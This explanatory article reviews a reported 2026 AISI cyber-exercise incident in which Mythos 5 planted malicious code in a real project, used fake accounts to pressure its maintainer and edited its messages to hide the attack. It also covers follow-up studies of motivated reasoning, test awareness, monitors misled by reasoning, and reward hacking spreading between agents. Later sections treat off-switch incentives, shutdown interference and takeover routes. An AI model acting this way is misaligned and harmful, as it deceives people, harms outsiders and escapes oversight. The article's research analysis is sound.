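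### The hacking exercise that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 43 of the runs the agent was Mythos 5, which its American developer, Anthropic, supplies only to selected partners, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

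The institute wanted to find the limit of what these models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone, since developers train models to behave well and such an instruction had not seemed necessary before.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. This is a supply-chain attack, which can reach everyone who uses the software. It then created several fake people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to make them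 look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

A mistake in the instructions explains some of this, because in a number of runs it led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond what was permitted in some runs where they had everything they needed to finish the exercise properly.

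The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Staff learned of them on the morning of 28 July, when a general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Detection took up to three days because nobody was monitoring the exercise live. Staff then ended every run within an hour, which was easy because the agents ran on the institute's own machines and never tried to break out of them.

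OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also had tests in 2026 that reached the real internet, for different reasons. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

### Replaying the attack

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published a study of why the model had behaved this way. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues for looking beyond computer security because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks without supervision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

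The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments in detail. An agent can't keep its whole history in view during a long task, so its software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added information to it and restarted the agent from there. A second program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing the agent did reached anyone.

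The additions stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model about its situation instead of letting it continue.

After about four additions to its summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They point out that such an order would normally come from the user or operator, and that a model might take it more seriously from them. Still, a robot that ignored about one stop instruction in eight would be too dangerous to use near a road crew.

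These rates don't measure how often the model would attack in general, because each replay began after the agent had chosen its target and prepared the code. Anthropic's own replays also started partway through. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. That comparison is more useful than either figure alone because every model started from the same point.

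The agent's written reasoning helps to explain the gap between its answers and its conduct. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI character planted by the testers. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad inference like this one. Mythos 5 made them more often than any other model, and all the ones they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been careless, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion.

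They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the bias is towards finishing the task, though they would need to know more about the model's training to be confident. In earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, the model's behavior was easier to excuse because its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The institute's exercise gave the model no such assurance.

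Biased reasoning also weakens monitoring by a second program that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of those earlier incidents, because the reasoning made the attack look like part of the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately. Both may be right, since the incidents were different. But a record that the agent doesn't write is safer evidence than its reasoning. The institute caught the July agents through their network traffic, and a robot's position and motor readings could be used in the same way.

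### Did newer models behave better?

To find out how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models. The table shows how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
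| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much comes from models complying because they noticed the test, which is the "performative compliance" that worried Hernandez Delgado.

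By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took such actions more often than the company's two earlier models. However, in 89% of its runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might act differently if it thought they were genuine.

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring because when it, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. A model that stops because of a practical obstacle may not stop once it is more capable or has better tools.

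One possible safeguard is to have a separate copy of the model review any action that could hurt someone. Mythos 5's answers were better than its conduct, so a reviewer might have stopped some of the attacks. But it usually gave the right answer only after the researchers had added several clear facts. With only the information from the original exercise, the reviewer would probably have made the same mistake as the agent.

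Limits outside the model are more dependable. The institute's agents could reach a stranger's software project only because the institute had left their internet access open. The physical equivalent is testing a robot behind a fence, with someone present who can cut its power.

### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

Agents in the July exercise picked up accounts that another agent had left for them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

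Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. An agent could submit honest code anyway or report the fault. It could also cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When they could see that a teammate's cheat had passed and that the system had marked it "accepted", 94% cheated. Of the agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

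Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Even after a cheat is rejected, the next agent can still see code that gets past the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

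In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated when they were warned before the system had labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when they were warned after the system had accepted it.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. When agents had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation, they cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

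Today's robotaxis mostly don't learn this way. A Waymo doesn't read about another Waymo's illegal U-turn and copy it. The results matter more for robots run by AI agents that share notes. For example, a delivery robot might save four minutes by cutting through a hospital's ambulance bay, and the company's system might mark the delivery "completed". Other robots looking for a fast route could then read the record and do the same, without a hacker hijacking the fleet or an engineer approving the shortcut.

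The company could reduce this risk by marking a delivery as successful only after checking that the route was legal, much as Vaid recommends hidden tests for code. It might also delete illegal routes from the shared record instead of labelling them "rejected", though Vaid hasn't tested whether deletion works. A police notice about one robot would do little if the others could still find the shortcut in the record.

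This extrapolates from programming problems that each had one known fault, and Vaid inserted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A robot on the street also gets feedback that a programming test doesn't provide, such as an ambulance arriving while the robot is in an ambulance bay.

### Why teams of agents overlook dangers

A team of AI agents can cause harm even if none of its members cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

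The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between staying within the budget and treating enough of the patients with sepsis.

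Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. With a preview version of Mythos, the team's programs missed about 16 more sepsis patients out of 28 than a single agent's programs did, a difference of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other Anthropic models and at most 5 points for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and found that teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, were less likely to notice the missed patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Accounting statistically for those differences removed 84% of the safety gap.

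The explanation fitted less well in a second task, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. In that task, the preview version of Mythos had the smallest gap of the five models, only 3 points. A developer can't assume that a model that works safely in one kind of team will work safely in another.

The researchers tried a group chat, several forms of peer review, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but these obvious remedies didn't work reliably. It helped most to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the job.

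Fleets of robots could have the same problem. Suppose one agent sets the speed of a warehouse's robots and another decides how much they carry. The first raises the speed by half, and the second doubles each robot's total weight. Both stay within their own limits. With the same braking force, a robot that used to stop in 1 metre now needs 4.5 metres, but neither agent is responsible for checking stopping distances.

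A safety lead would have that job. Abbott and Sarch's Responsible Person is a similar role for a human. A warehouse should probably have both, because a safety lead running the same model as the other agents could share their blind spots. All five models in this study came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

### The off-switch game

The agents in July stopped when the institute ended their runs. Whether a more capable robot would let people stop it depends partly on what it stands to gain. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed this question with a simple model they called the off-switch game.

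The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives a person the chance to switch it off. It wants whatever the person wants but isn't sure what that is. Say there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a reliable person will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting is worth

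0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by waiting. Nobody has to order it to respect the off switch, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, vetoing good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This is still better than switching off as long as the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time. The robot becomes much less tolerant of human error as it grows more confident:

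| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable person | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.2 from a perfect supervisor and loses by waiting for one who is wrong more than 2% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by asking, so even a short delay is a reason not to.

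This is dangerous when the robot's confidence is unjustified. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that if programmers wrongly describe what people might want, a robot of this type can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. It can then be confident but wrong, which is when people most need to be able to shut it down. Mythos 5's reasoning in the replays illustrates a similar danger. The more firmly an agent concludes that its target is simulated, the less reason it has to check with anyone.

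The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to give the person what they want. If its only goal is to complete a delivery, a veto would prevent that, so the robot never gains by asking. In some laboratory tests, AI models trying to finish a task have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Engineers can try to keep robots uncertain about what people want, as Russell has long recommended. They should also build off switches that work whether or not the robot sees a reason to allow a shutdown.

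### From capability to catastrophe

Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose control of AI. They argue that a system could acquire aims that differ from ours, become good at avoiding correction, and gain the physical means to achieve its aims.

An AI agent's aims could go wrong because developers don't write them directly. They reward a model for results that score well, and those aren't always the results they want, as Vaid's faulty tests show. The resulting aim needn't be sinister. Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to finish an exercise. But a powerful enough system can do great damage if it pursues its task and gives too little weight to other people.

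Developers can reply that they find and fix such faults, and Anthropic's later models did much better in the institute's simulations. To keep fixing them, developers must be able to tell whether a model has improved or has only recognised that it is being tested.

The next part of the argument is that almost any aim gives a system a reason to avoid interference. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off. Money, computing power and allies are also useful for almost any task. In a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that the drives to survive and dominate come from evolution, so machines won't have them unless engineers put them in.

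Their objection works against the robot rebels of fiction, but Russell's robot needs only the ability to plan ahead, not a survival instinct. Similarly, Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer because deception looked useful, though nobody had asked it to. But it never attacked the institute's own systems. The July test is therefore good evidence that a capable agent will use harmful means that nobody suggested, but it is not evidence of an agent trying to stay in power.

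Each part of the argument may be plausible, but the argument fails unless all of them are true. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six claims, gave each a probability of between 40% and 95%, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to the probabilities chosen. Six claims at 90% each give 53%, while six at 50% give less than 2%.

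### The November 2026 warnings

Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports two warnings from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that companies are rewarding models for high scores instead of real help, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

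Both men know the technology extremely well, and Christiano's diagnosis fits the experiments described here, but forecasting is a different skill. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists. Christiano's three-year estimate is also a prediction about people as well as technology, since a takeover depends on how much access people give these systems and how quickly they respond to early failures.

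In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power over the world. They expect organisations to limit that power through ordinary measures such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They also think important uses will spread over decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

The July test offers some support to both sides. A cautious maintainer stopped one of the most capable models with an ordinary code review, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have predicted. But they rely on organisations to restrict and monitor AI agents, and a government institute that specialises in AI safety did neither in this exercise. If such an institute can fail to keep up with its own models, a delivery company probably can too.

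These tests give little support to Christiano's specific date. The agents failed to win over one maintainer, and taking control of a country would be much harder. But that failure is weak evidence about the models of 2029, because AI is improving quickly. It seems reasonable to take the danger seriously without knowing whether it is three years away or much further off.

### Would a takeover require robots?

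An AI system without robots could still do a lot through people and existing machines. It could steal money, hire workers who didn't know who was paying them, blackmail officials, break into the computers that run power grids, or hijack other people's robots. Mythos 5 attempted to work through a person on a small scale when it tried to get a human maintainer to approve its code. An AI may therefore not need robots to seize control, though armed robots would make it much harder to resist.

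Keeping control without people's help is a different problem. AI runs on chips in data centres, which depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. If 9% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in a little over seven years. The power would probably fail long before that, since grids need constant repairs. Čapek's robots face a similar problem after winning their war, because they don't know how to make more robots.

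A system that killed or drove away its human workers would need machines to replace them, and there are far too few today. China may build 100,000 humanoid robots this year, mostly for limited jobs, while about 3.5 billion people worldwide have work.

A takeover could leave people in their jobs. Workers might keep a power station running because the AI system paid them, threatened them, or hid that it was in charge. Dictators have always depended on people who would rather not obey them. That dependence gives workers some leverage, because they can strike or sabotage the equipment. Each job that a robot takes over reduces that leverage.

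This suggests that a system planning a takeover would do better to wait until robots were plentiful. But if its developer was going to replace it with a new model in six months, waiting would mean losing its chance, so it might act even with poor odds. A shortage of robots is therefore only partial protection.

The number of robots also matters less than what they can do. A few thousand machines that could repair a power station and one another might keep it running, while a million robot vacuums couldn't.
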